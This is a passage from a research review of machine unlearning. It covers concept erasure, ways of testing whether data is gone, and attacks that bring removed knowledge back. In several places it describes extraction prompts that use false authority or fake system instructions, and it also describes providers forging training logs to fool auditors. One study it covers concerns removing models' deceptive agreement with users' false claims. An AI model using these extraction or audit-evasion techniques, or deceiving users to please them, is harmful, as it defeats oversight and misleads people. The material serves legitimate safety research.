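A phrase whose embedding has a dot product of 0.8 with that of the erased name undergoes 80% of the edit, whether it names a similar artist or describes the same one. The developer can protect similar artists by listing them in $P$ and catch other descriptions of the erased artist by adding them to $E$, but has to think of them beforehand.

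In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) measured the damage to other concepts in a version of Stable Diffusion that could reliably draw 60 styles and 20 objects. They scored related and unrelated concepts separately, so after removing a style they could compare the other styles with the objects. The closer a concept's text embedding was to that of the erased concept, the worse the model retained it. The damage was small after one removal but grew rapidly over successive removals.

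One of the methods they tested was concept ablation, which trains the model to treat the target as a broader "anchor" concept. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, reported that it preserved closely related concepts, but *All but One* (2023) found that it also altered nearby ones. Lee and colleagues reduced the damage by restricting each update to directions at right angles to those of similar concepts. All their test prompts named the style, so the results do not show whether an indirect description would still produce it.

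*CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for targeting one concept without considering related ones. Gandikota and colleagues report that a generic prompt can make ESD erase synonyms as well, but the choice of layers probably matters even more. When erasing Van Gogh, ESD-x left other artists almost untouched, while ESD-u removed parts of many artists' styles. ESD-u was more effective against indirect descriptions, however. In the UCE experiments, it reduced nudity by 64% on a test of 4,703 prompts, many of which never mention nudity, while UCE, which edits only the text layers, reduced it by 49%. ESD-u also changed pictures for ordinary prompts about twice as much as UCE did (a visual difference of 0.23 against 0.12).

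## How can anyone tell whether the information is gone?

How much a tester can find out depends partly on how much of the model they can access. Someone who can only ask questions has to judge by the answers. Someone who also sees the output probabilities can check whether the model gives a deleted text a suspiciously high probability. A tester with access to the activations can look for traces of the information that don't show up in the output, and one with the weights can train the network further and see whether the knowledge comes back. Shankar and colleagues note that most published evaluations of language models assume an attacker who can only ask questions, and think this understates the threat in most real deployments.

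### Judging by the answers

A model may answer a question correctly after unlearning because it still knows the fact or because it guessed. TOFU's main score, forget quality, therefore compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference, which can only guess. For each question about a forgotten author, one computes a truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}$$

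Both probabilities are adjusted for answer length. If the model gives the wrong answers an average probability of 0.05 and the correct one 0.5, then $R = 0.1$, and the model has clearly learned the fact. If it gives them similar probabilities, $R$ is close to 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the values of $R$ from the two models by finding the cut-off where the share of questions with a lower $R$ differs most between them. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of values came from the same distribution.

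A high p-value is weak evidence of forgetting when there are few questions. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions about 2 authors, 1% of the total. At that size, a gap of 12 questions (30 percentage points) still passes the usual 0.05 threshold, with a p-value of 0.054. With the 400 questions of the 10% set, the largest gap that passes is about 10 points.

Forget quality also depends only on the probabilities of answers written in advance, and a model can score well on these while still writing out the fact when asked. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU's invented authors and used four methods to make it forget two of them. A second language model then questioned the result in eight styles, including direct questions, role play, false claims of authority and multiple choice. When a question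 failed, the second model reworded it and tried again. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Recovery rate, all styles | Direct questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
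| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% | – | – |

By this measure, unlearning lowered the recovery rate by only 3 to 15 percentage points. Prompts that used false authority or fake system instructions recovered the most, at 82.5% to 90.0%, but direct questions did nearly as well. The disagreement with forget quality therefore probably comes more from reading what the model writes than from clever questioning. The differences in forget quality are also smaller than they look, because with 40 questions, p-values of 0.999, 0.919 and 0.765 correspond to largest gaps of 3, 5 and 6 questions.

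The recovery rates may be too high, however. Gupta and colleagues had one person check ten responses without seeing the automatic scores, and the person's judgements matched the scores on seven. In one of the other three, the model gave the wrong professions for both of an author's parents, yet the response scored 0.739. Gupta and colleagues count the automatic scores' strong correlation with word overlap ($r = 0.924$) in their favour, but a false answer phrased like the true one also shares many words with it. A retrained reference model writes fluent, wrong answers of this kind, so it might also have a considerable recovery rate. They compared their results with the model before unlearning, not with a retrained reference.

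Some recoveries may also be guesses. In the study's main example, the SimNPO model correctly placed the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti in Kuwait City, which it could have guessed from his name. But guessing can't explain every case. The AltPO model named the prize he had won, and the NPO model reproduced a whole sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. Some of the knowledge clearly survived, but the study does not establish how much.

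Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without special framing. Of 1,116 responses, 2.95% overlapped enough with the correct answer to count as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. These figures are not directly comparable with the English ones because they use a different measure, and nobody had checked its threshold against human judgement.

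The study covers one small model and two invented people, and Gupta and colleagues caution that real personal information may behave differently. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a blog post on the study, describes how information can look forgotten and still be recoverable. That conclusion seems right even if the true recovery rates are much lower.

### Was this text in the training data?

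In the same study, NPO and AltPO had identical forget quality on the 1% set. But on a privacy measure based on membership inference, where the ideal score is zero, NPO scored 29.43 and AltPO scored −5.41.

*Deep Unlearn* (2024) describes the simple version of membership inference, in which the tester computes the model's loss on two equally large sets of examples and trains a classifier to tell the sets apart by their losses. To test unlearning, the tester fills one set with forgotten examples and the other with examples the model never trained on. The unlearning passes if the classifier does no better than chance.

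This treats all examples alike, but some are easy for any model. An ordinary photograph of a cat has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while a strange one has a high loss unless the model memorised it. No single cut-off suits both. Per-example tests solve this by working out what to expect for each example separately. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) presented what it believed to be the first adaptation of the leading test of this kind, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), to unlearning. The version now known as U-LiRA works roughly as follows:

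1. Train many similar models (shadow models) on random selections of the data, so that some train on example $x$ and others don't.
2. Run the unlearning method on them. One group has now trained on $x$ and unlearned it, and the other has never trained on it.
3. Record a score for $x$ in every model, such as the logit of the correct answer, and fit a normal distribution to each group's scores.
4. Compute the same score $s$ in the model under test, and compare its density $p_u(s)$ in the unlearned group with its density $p_n(s)$ in the group that never trained on $x$.

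If both groups are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model once trained on $x$ is

$$\frac{p_u(s)}{p_u(s)+p_n(s)}$$

Suppose the unlearned group's scores average 2.5 and the other group's average 1.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A score of 2.2 then has a 0.94 probability of coming from the unlearned group. If the unlearning were perfect, the two distributions would be the same and the probability would be 0.5 for every forgotten example. The test can also detect a method that overshoots, as gradient difference did on TOFU.

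*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) applied U-LiRA to 5,120 unlearned image models and found that it generally outperformed a simple test, even though the simple test had the advantage of training on outputs from the model it was judging. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) reports that these experiments started from 256 trained models with 40 random forget sets each, and it used 50 models for its own evaluation. Training a large language model even 50 times is infeasible.

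Researchers often summarise a membership test by its average accuracy, which can hide serious leaks. For example, two tests might be run on 1,000 forgotten examples, each one person's record, and 1,000 that the model never trained on. The first test recognises 50 of the forgotten examples with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, so its accuracy is 51.25%. The second reaches the same accuracy through a very slight advantage on every example. If each test wrongly flags only 1% of the examples the model never trained on, the first finds about 6% of the forgotten examples and the second about 1.2%, compared with 1% for pure guessing. Researchers can therefore detect the 50 people whose records are still recognisable much more easily from this measure, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, than from average accuracy.

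*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that an attacker wants these tests to recognise the removed examples, while an evaluator hopes they will fail. A developer who chooses a weak test therefore makes their own method look better.

### Looking at activations and weights

Guo, Syed and colleagues trained classifiers, called probes, to read athletes' sports from a model's activations. A tester must try a probe on athletes it did not train on, because a layer in a modern language model has thousands of values, and with only 40 athletes, even a linear probe could match any assignment of sports, including a random one. This check works for sports because many athletes share each one, but it doesn't work for a fact that is true of only one person, such as the title of her book.

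A successful probe should be compared with the same probe on a retrained reference, because a name alone may hint at the answer. Its success also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes. An unsuccessful probe is even weaker evidence, because a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear one easily detects, as in the four-point example.

Activations may also help when the provider is dishonest. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, faked unlearning in image classifiers. They faked the removal of a whole class by retraining only the final layer, so that the network gave confused answers for that class. They faked the removal of single pictures by recognising those exact pictures and returning the kind of answer the model gives for pictures outside its training data. The fakes passed tests based on outputs at least 97%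 of the time on average, although everything before the final layer was unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the activations of the original and unlearned networks instead. They measure four changes in a forgotten picture's activations: which units are active, the overall direction, which other pictures lie closest, and how close pictures with the same label lie. At least two of these must change clearly more for forgotten pictures than for retained ones. The check was right in 98.9% of cases for whole classes and 94.9% for single pictures, and it rejected over 99% of the fakes. But it assumes that the system running the network reports the true activations. It also detects change rather than removal, so it would probably accept a method such as RMU, which scrambles activations, even if the knowledge could be recovered.

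Large changes may also reach well beyond the target. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, try to tell targeted change from general damage. They use three sets of text: the material to forget, material from the same field that the model should keep, and general text. For each set $C$, they compute the diagonal Fisher score of every weight in the main matrices. If $F$ lists the scores before unlearning and $F'$ lists them afterwards, the shift is

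$$\Delta(C) = \frac{\lVert F(C) - F'(C)\rVert}{\lVert F(C)\rVert} \times 100\%$$

If all three shifts are below 1.5%, TRIAGE calls the update a no-op. It calls the update globally destructive if the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three quarters of the larger of the other two. Otherwise the update is partially localised if the forget text shifted more than the related text, and collateral dominant if it did not. Here are three of the 12 methods, as used to remove the hazardous knowledge in WMDP from Llama-3.1-8B, with 95% confidence intervals:

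| Method | Forget text | Related text | General text | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.23 ± 0.18 | No-op |
| RMU | 7.05 ± 0.32 | 6.04 ± 1.19 | 0.24 ± 0.17 | Partially localised |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43 ± 0.18 | 6.62 ± 1.11 | 0.50 ± 1.06 | Collateral dominant |

The comparison with related text is valuable because RMU looks almost harmless on general text alone. On related text, it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, about a hundredfold. The classes are less convincing. RMU and Adaptive-RMU fall into different classes, but each method's intervals for forget and related text overlap, so the distinction may be noise. TRIAGE also measures changes in the curvature of the loss, but it finds changes of 22% to 29% even for no-op methods, which suggests that much of any curvature reading is estimation error.

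Ataee and Triantafillou find that the same method can fall into different classes on different models and benchmarks. They stress that a large shift does not prove removal. A small shift is not always a failure either. They suggest that removing a few facts the model learned late and shallowly, as in TOFU, may need little change, while removing a widespread ability may need much more.

In the strictest kind of test, the relearning test, the tester trains the unlearned network briefly and measures how fast the removed knowledge returns.

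### Can the weights prove that the data is gone?

Even someone with perfect access to the weights may not be able to tell whether a provider has unlearned a person's data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that training can produce the same weights with or without a given example. A training step uses the average gradient over a batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2 and the step size is 0.1. A batch with gradients 1 and 5 and a batch with gradients 2 and 4 both average 3, so either one moves the weight to 1.7. If someone asks the provider to delete the example with gradient 5, the provider can claim that it used the second batch.

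The provider can repeat this for every step that involved the example to get a complete training record that omits it and ends in exactly the same weights. If a definition of unlearning requires only that the weights could be reached without the example, the provider has met it without changing the weights.

Large batches make such forgery easier because their averages vary less. If single gradients have variance $\sigma^2$ around their mean, the chance that the average of $b$ of them lies at least $\varepsilon$ from that mean is at most $\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$. Thudi and colleagues tried forgery on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They sampled many batches without the deleted example and kept the one whose step came closest to the original step. The weights after the forged step differed from the true ones by less than $10^{-4}$, and by about $10^{-6}$ with suitably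 large batches.

The argument rules out any definition of unlearning based on a single set of weights. It is a weaker objection to exact unlearning, which is defined by the distribution of results over many runs. U-LiRA compares many runs for the same reason. But Thudi and colleagues add that a provider who controls how batches are drawn could also imitate this distribution. They conclude that auditors must check the procedure that produced the weights.

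The provider can log the weights and the batch at each training step so that an auditor can repeat any step. The auditor must allow a small error because different computers round differently, and a forged step can pass if it falls within that error. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to reduce this error to zero. The provider can run the training inside a sealed part of a processor, or supply a cryptographic proof that each step was computed correctly. A user can also plant marked examples, such as pictures with a special pattern and a false label, and then ask for their deletion. If the pattern still produces the false label afterwards, the provider has cheated.

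Zhang, Chen and colleagues attacked these schemes in two ways, again on image classifiers. In the first attack, the provider retrains without the deleted pictures but replaces each one with a similar picture chosen to have the same effect. Every step is genuine, so the log passes with zero error, and the planted examples don't expose the attack either. In the second attack, the provider edits the original log. Most steps then have an error below $10^{-3}$, which a tolerant auditor would accept.

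Their results on the deleted pictures are less alarming than the paper's title, because neither attack both kept the information and passed every check. On one standard set of photographs, the original network scored 100.0 on the deleted pictures and an honestly retrained one scored 83.6. The first attack scored 83.8 or 82.4, depending on how the provider chose the replacements, so the network seems to have kept almost nothing that honest retraining would have removed. This attack was also slightly slower than honest retraining. The second attack kept everything, scoring 100.0, but the planted examples exposed it almost every time, and a check with zero tolerance should too.

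But planted examples are not reliable on their own. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) reports that an untrusted provider can get past existing checks by fine-tuning the model. It proposes asking for the deletion of one example and then testing a different one whose classification depends on it, so that the provider can't pass by patching only the requested example. The loophole in the first attack looks easier to close, because an auditor could require the provider to draw batches using random numbers that neither side can choose. Thudi and colleagues also call for constraints on the training process.

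For language models, the bigger problem is that proof that a provider ran a procedure is only as useful as the procedure itself. Proof of retraining without a record would show that the record had no influence on the model, although copies elsewhere in the data might still have some. But even a flawless proof that the provider ran NPO would not show that the information is gone. Until a procedure with guarantees is practical for large models, auditors still have to search for remaining knowledge.

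### When a search finds nothing

If a search recovers a fact nobody could guess, the fact is still there, but a failed search doesn't rule out that another attempt would succeed. If 300 randomly chosen questions all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar questions would succeed. But an attacker doesn't choose questions at random and needs only one that works. Someone who had tried only the translated questions on the four models in the Microsoft study would have recovered almost nothing. A search can also miss knowledge in modules that the test questions never activate, or in notes that an agent keeps outside the model.

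A failed search is stronger evidence that the information is gone if the tester runs the same search on two other models. It should succeed on the model before unlearning, since otherwise it is too weak to find the information. It should also fail on a model retrained without the information, since otherwise lucky guesses are being counted as finds. Outside benchmarks such as TOFU, testers can usually make only the first comparison.

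## Why does removed knowledge return, and can removal be made to last?

Brief further training often brings removed knowledge back, probably because unlearning changes the weights only slightly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, point out that three common benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, while the original training of Llama 3 8B peaked at 0.0003. Developers take small steps, and usually add a retain term, to preserve the model's other abilities, so the weights stay close to the values that encoded the removed knowledge.

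Suppose that near the weights where unlearning ends, the unlearning loss rises as $\tfrac12 h d^2$, where $d$ is the distance moved and $h$ is the curvature. A move of 0.1 then raises the loss by 5 if $h = 1000$, but by only 0.05 if $h = 10$. If unlearning ends in a sharp minimum (large $h$), even a small change to the weights in the wrong direction can undo it.

### Rounding the weights

The push need not come from training. Companies often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A simple version with $N$ bits rounds each weight $w$ in a block to a multiple of a step $\Delta$:

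$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight in the block is 0.8, then with 4 bits $\Delta = 0.1$. Suppose unlearning changed a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Both values round to 0.3, so rounding erases the change. With 8 bits, $\Delta = 0.00625$, and the two values round to different numbers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on the BBC articles and the Harry Potter books from MUSE. When the methods included a retain term, the unlearned models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%. Rounding adds no information about Harry Potter, so whatever came back must already have been in the weights, which is strong evidence of suppression.

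Larger learning rates make the change big enough to survive rounding, but they also damage the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues limited the damage by updating only the modules that mattered most to the forget set. They report that this helped, but the result depended heavily on the settings.

### Training on some facts brings back others

Relearning tests are harder to interpret than rounding tests, because training on the forgotten facts may teach them again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by using facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. If the model then answered questions about those 157 correctly, the retraining had recovered knowledge that was still in the model.

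They tested three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers) on historical dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They counted only unlearned models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's held-out accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from the original training, it was at least 88% with every method.

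That figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, an unlearned model that scores 57% has a recovery rate of 88%. A model answering at random would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 38%. Measured from chance, the unlearned model has still regained about 80% of the original's advantage.

Deeb and Roger also made up birthdays, taught them to the model in an extra round of training and then removed them. Their results suggest that removal is more durable for knowledge learned this way than for knowledge from the original training. In TOFU, the model also learns about invented authors in a late round of training, so removal that lasts on TOFU may not last for real subjects.

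A removed behaviour can return just as quickly. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two models with 32 billion weights. The models gave the right answer when asked neutrally, but often agreed with a user's false claim when instructed to please the user. Their method, PACT, trains the model to recognise this pressure and still answer honestly. The table shows how often an automatic check found the model asserting the false claim on held-out questions.

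| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.1% | 63.1% |
| After PACT | 2.9% | 6.8% |
| After 10 further steps on deceptive answers from the forget set | 59.3% | 78.6% |
| After 10 further steps on deceptive answers to unseen questions | 71.8% | 77.7% |

After training on the same ten examples, the original models gave in on only 44% and 31% of the questions where they had previously resisted. Tang and Khanna therefore think the training mostly reactivated the old behaviour. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the original models were hardest to sway on those questions. In other versions Tang and Khanna tested, 100 steps of training on the model's own honest answers did not bring the deception back.

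### Erased pictures

Image generators may be less stable, because training on harmless pictures can restore an erased concept. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) calls this concept resurgence. In one experiment, the researchers erased ten celebrities from an image generator with a method called MACE and then trained it further. Resurgence reached 12% after 20 training steps on 250 samples, and 16% after 1,000 steps on 50 samples. It increased with both the number of samples and the number of steps.

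In another test, they erased the concept of cars from Stable Diffusion 1.4. After further training, the model drew a car when asked for a photo of an airplane. A user could therefore get an image of an erased concept without asking for it or trying to restore the concept.

*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) instead restored erased concepts through targeted training. The researchers used pictures of the concepts with DreamBooth, a common tool for teaching a generator a new person or object. Because DreamBooth can also teach concepts a model never had, proving that the erased model still held them would require the same test on a model that had never learned them.

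### Flat minima and simulated attacks

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for a flat minimum instead of a sharp one. It minimises the highest loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert e\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + e)$$

In the earlier example with $\rho = 0.1$, a sharp minimum with a loss of 0 and $h = 1000$ has a worst nearby loss of 5. A flat minimum with a loss of 0.2 and $h = 10$ has a worst nearby loss of 0.25, so SAM selects the flat one. This protects only against weight changes of up to about $\rho$, and an attacker can make larger ones.

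Tamper-resistant training (TAR) prepares the model for longer attacks. At each step, it makes a temporary copy of the model, trains the copy for several steps as an attacker would, and computes the weight change that would undo the attack's effect on the copy. It then applies that change to the real model. The aim is a model on which the simulated attack fails.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on WMDP's biology questions, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the number of further training steps, with the final accuracy in brackets. Each column is for a different learning rate, shown as a multiple of the smallest. Runs seem to have ended at about 60% accuracy or after 510 steps.

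| Method | Smallest rate | 5 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 510 (55.8%) | 40 (62.5%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (65.1%) |
| NPO | 510 (50.6%) | 66 (61.3%) | 40 (61.6%) | 46 (63.1%) |
| NPO with SAM | 510 (45.6%) | 73 (60.5%) | 43 (62.6%) | 63 (65.1%) |
| TAR | 510 (30.7%) | 126 (60.9%) | 66 (63.8%) | 66 (61.8%) |

TAR kept accuracy close to chance at the smallest learning rate. At five times that rate, it delayed recovery by about 60 steps compared with NPO but did not prevent it. Adding SAM to NPO made little difference except at the smallest rate.

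Tang and Khanna added a simulated attacker to a simpler relative of PACT, which makes each training step take ten times as much computation. After training on ten deceptive examples from the forget set, the flagged rate was 4.0% on QwQ and 10.7% on the other model, compared with 65.2% and 82.5% without the simulated attacker. But the protection failed on QwQ at 25 examples. Tripling the learning rate assumed in the simulation also brought the rates back up to 72.9% and 49.5%.

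The simulated attacker also made the models somewhat worse at following harmless instructions from the operator. Tang and Khanna found that QwQ originally followed 94.2% of these instructions. It followed 74.8% after the simpler unlearning method alone and 70.6% when the simulated attacker was added, so most of the total drop came from the unlearning method. Tang and Khanna did not report combining the simulated attacker with PACT, which had preserved this ability.

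### Changes that are harder to reverse

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, propose unlearning by changing parts of the activations that further training barely affects. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. A few directions accounted for most of the variation on the forget texts. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change.

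With a simplified model of training, they estimate the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction $k$ as

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\sigma_k^2T = 3$ for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change there. Along a direction with a hundredth of that variance, it reverses only about 3%.

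Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. The test used Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP's cybersecurity questions, with 80% of the questions for retraining and the rest for measuring accuracy. The original model scored 57.6%. After unlearning with MLP Breaking, an existing method, retraining brought accuracy back to 55.8%. Adding CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients, lowered this to 37.2%, and adding MCU as well lowered it to 31.6%. General knowledge was almost unchanged, with an MMLU score of 64.7% compared with 65.1% originally.

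These are among the best results for a removal applied after training, although CIR accounts for most of the gain. With MLP Breaking and MCU but no CIR, accuracy returned to 52.0%. Xiao and colleagues also report that accuracy rose by 5.7 points during relearning with all three methods, and by 17.0 points without MCU. That comparison overstates MCU's benefit, because the model without it started at 20.2%, which is below chance, so part of its rise was only a return to guessing.

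Xiao and colleagues also tried removing the same number of random or less dominant directions. This helped much less, which supports their explanation. They found SAM's benefits inconsistent across their tests.

Gradient sealing aims instead to stop an attacker's training from changing the relevant weights. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that many language models contain gates, units whose output barely changes when their input is very negative. For the common SiLU gate, the slope is 0.5 at an input of 0 but only about $-0.0004$ at $-10$. Gradient descent multiplies the training signal by this slope, so very little of it gets through.

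The method works as follows:

1. Train a temporary copy of the model on forbidden material and record which gates' inputs rise.
2. Discard the copy and return to the original weights.
3. Train the original to push those inputs below a negative threshold $\tau$ on forbidden material, while suppressing the forbidden answers and preserving normal performance.

For a gate input $u$, the extra penalty is $\max(0,\, u-\tau)^2$, which disappears once the input is low enough.

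Li, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on WMDP after 125 steps of relearning. On the biology questions, accuracy was 34.1% with sealing, 34.8% with RMU and 65.4% with no defence. On the cybersecurity questions, it was 30.2% with sealing, 31.1% with NPO and 43.8% with no defence. These are single runs, and sealing's margins over the older methods are small.

They also tested whether sealing could stop a model from learning about invented authors absent from its earlier training. With a model of 9 billion weights, an attacker who used different facts about the authors from those used in the defence got the model to reproduce 92.9% of the target text on the main measure, compared with 90.9% without any defence. Sealing did better on several smaller models. One reason for the limited effect may be that sealing only partly weakens the gates' slopes. In a model with 2 billion weights, the average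 slope fell by about 24% on forbidden text and by 11% on text the model was supposed to handle normally.

### Starting from new weights

The developer can also replace the old weights through distillation, which trains a new, randomly initialized network to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. Suppressed knowledge that never affects those outputs cannot pass to the new network, so later training cannot uncover it there.

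However, the fresh network can still learn whatever shows up in the teacher's outputs. If the teacher gives a forgotten name a slightly higher probability than other names, and the fresh network trains on the full probabilities, it may pick up that preference. The developer therefore has to choose prompts and filter outputs carefully. Training a fresh network also takes much more computation than the brief updates used in most unlearning, and with too little training it would perform worse on everything.

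If a developer filters hazardous material out of the training data, the model never learns from it. This is the closest practical comparison to a retrained reference, but the developer must decide what to exclude before training and catch enough of it. The filtered model may still learn related science, which would give an attacker something to build on.

The *Deep Ignorance* models from O'Brien and colleagues have 6.9 billion weights each and include one trained on strongly filtered data and one trained on unfiltered data. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) gave both the same 293 training updates on WMDP's biology questions. Accuracy on held-out questions reached 60.0% for the unfiltered model and 45.3% for the filtered one. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argue that much of filtering's apparent advantage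 depends on how the weights are scaled.

Some weights in a network can be multiplied by a number and others divided by it without changing any output, but this changes the gradients, so the same attack can become faster or slower. After rescaling, the filtered model reached 69.3% accuracy on the questions used for training, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, although none of its training data had been removed.

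Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once scaling is taken into account. But on held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model reached 54.0% accuracy, still 6 points below the unfiltered one, with results varying by several points across only three runs. Held-out accuracy is more informative here because a model can memorise the answers to its training questions. Filtering may therefore have helped somewhat, but the original gap exaggerated its effect.

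### No information, yet fast relearning

One might still hope that a model with no information about the forbidden answers must take a long time to learn them. A network with two weights shows that this is not guaranteed. Let the input $x$ be $1$ or $-1$, let the correct answer equal $x$, and let the network output $abx$. Its loss is

$$L = \tfrac12(ab-1)^2$$

At $a=0$, $b=1$ the output is always zero, so it carries no information about the answer. But the gradient for $a$ is $-1$, so one step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the network then answers perfectly. At $a=0$, $b=0$ the output is also always zero, but both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

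The two networks have the same outputs and neither has any information left, yet one relearns immediately and the other never does. The information left at release is therefore not enough, by itself, to give a general guarantee against relearning. Removing information may still slow relearning in practice. The example is also easier than most real tasks, because the network receives the answer as its input and only needs to pass it on.

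In another experiment, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues made a very small language model unlearn a task. The unlearned model needed 252 steps on average to relearn it, while a model never trained on the task needed 75 to learn it. In one run, rescaling the unlearned model's weights cut the number of steps from 280 to 25 without changing its outputs. Slow relearning therefore does not show that little knowledge remains, because unlearning can also leave the weights hard to train.

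### Can a developer slow down every attacker?

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues looked for a defence whose effect they could prove. For a smooth convex loss, a fast standard method needs at most roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L\,d^2}{\epsilon}}$$

steps to get within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Here $d$ is the starting distance and $L$ now stands for a limit on the steepest curvature, not the loss. The formula suggests two ways to slow relearning. Doubling the distance doubles the bound, but a trained model usually starts close to good weights for a new task. Raising the curvature limit a hundredfold multiplies the bound by ten.

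High curvature in one direction can slow learning in all the others. Suppose the knowledge lies along a direction with curvature 1, and the developer adds another direction with curvature 10,000. Plain gradient descent then becomes unstable if its step size exceeds 0.0002. At a step size of 0.0001, each step covers only 0.01% of the remaining distance to the knowledge, so covering half the distance takes about 6,900 steps. The defence, SpecDef, creates these high-curvature directions by enlarging parts of some weight matrices and adding layers that cancel the effect on the output.

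Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that this slows ordinary training, and that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can make training fast again. The effort this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The result applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing convergence. Such a defence may prevent accidents or discourage unskilled users, but it won't stop a capable attacker who has the weights.

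### What a claim of durability should include

How durable RMU looks depends on the test. On WMDP's biology questions, the accuracy of models treated with RMU after relearning was 34.8% in the study by Li, Wang and colleagues, 49.8% in the one by Xiao and colleagues, and 62.5% after only 40 steps in the one by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues. The studies used different models and training procedures, so the differences don't show that any of them is wrong, but they do make it hard to call RMU durable or fragile without naming the attack.

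A developer could instead claim durability against a stated set of attacks $\mathfrak{A}$. Let $\theta_u$ be the unlearned model, $\theta_{-f}$ the retrained reference and $\mathrm{Acc}_V$ the accuracy on held-out questions. For every attack $a$ in the set, the claim would be

$$\mathrm{Acc}_V\big(a(\theta_u)\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{Acc}_V\big(a(\theta_{-f})\big) + \epsilon$$

Comparison with a retrained reference accounts for what an attack would teach even a model that never had the knowledge. If the reference is too expensive to train, the developer can set a fixed limit on accuracy instead, as Li, Wang and colleagues do. They also count an attack as successful only if the model stays useful for other work.

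The stated set should specify how much data and computation the attacker has, how closely the data resembles the forget set, and which learning rates and weights the tests cover. It should also include changes not intended as attacks, such as rounding, rescaling, ordinary later training and merging with another model. Tang and Khanna's result could then be reported as a removal that held against ten deceptive examples at the expected learning rate but failed at 25 examples on one of the two models.

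The right budget depends on what is being removed. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression enough when the goal is to stop a chatbot from reproducing protected text and users can only send it prompts. For hazardous knowledge, they call for equivalence to the retrained reference, which none of the methods they reviewed reliably achieves.

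## What changes when the network goes on learning?

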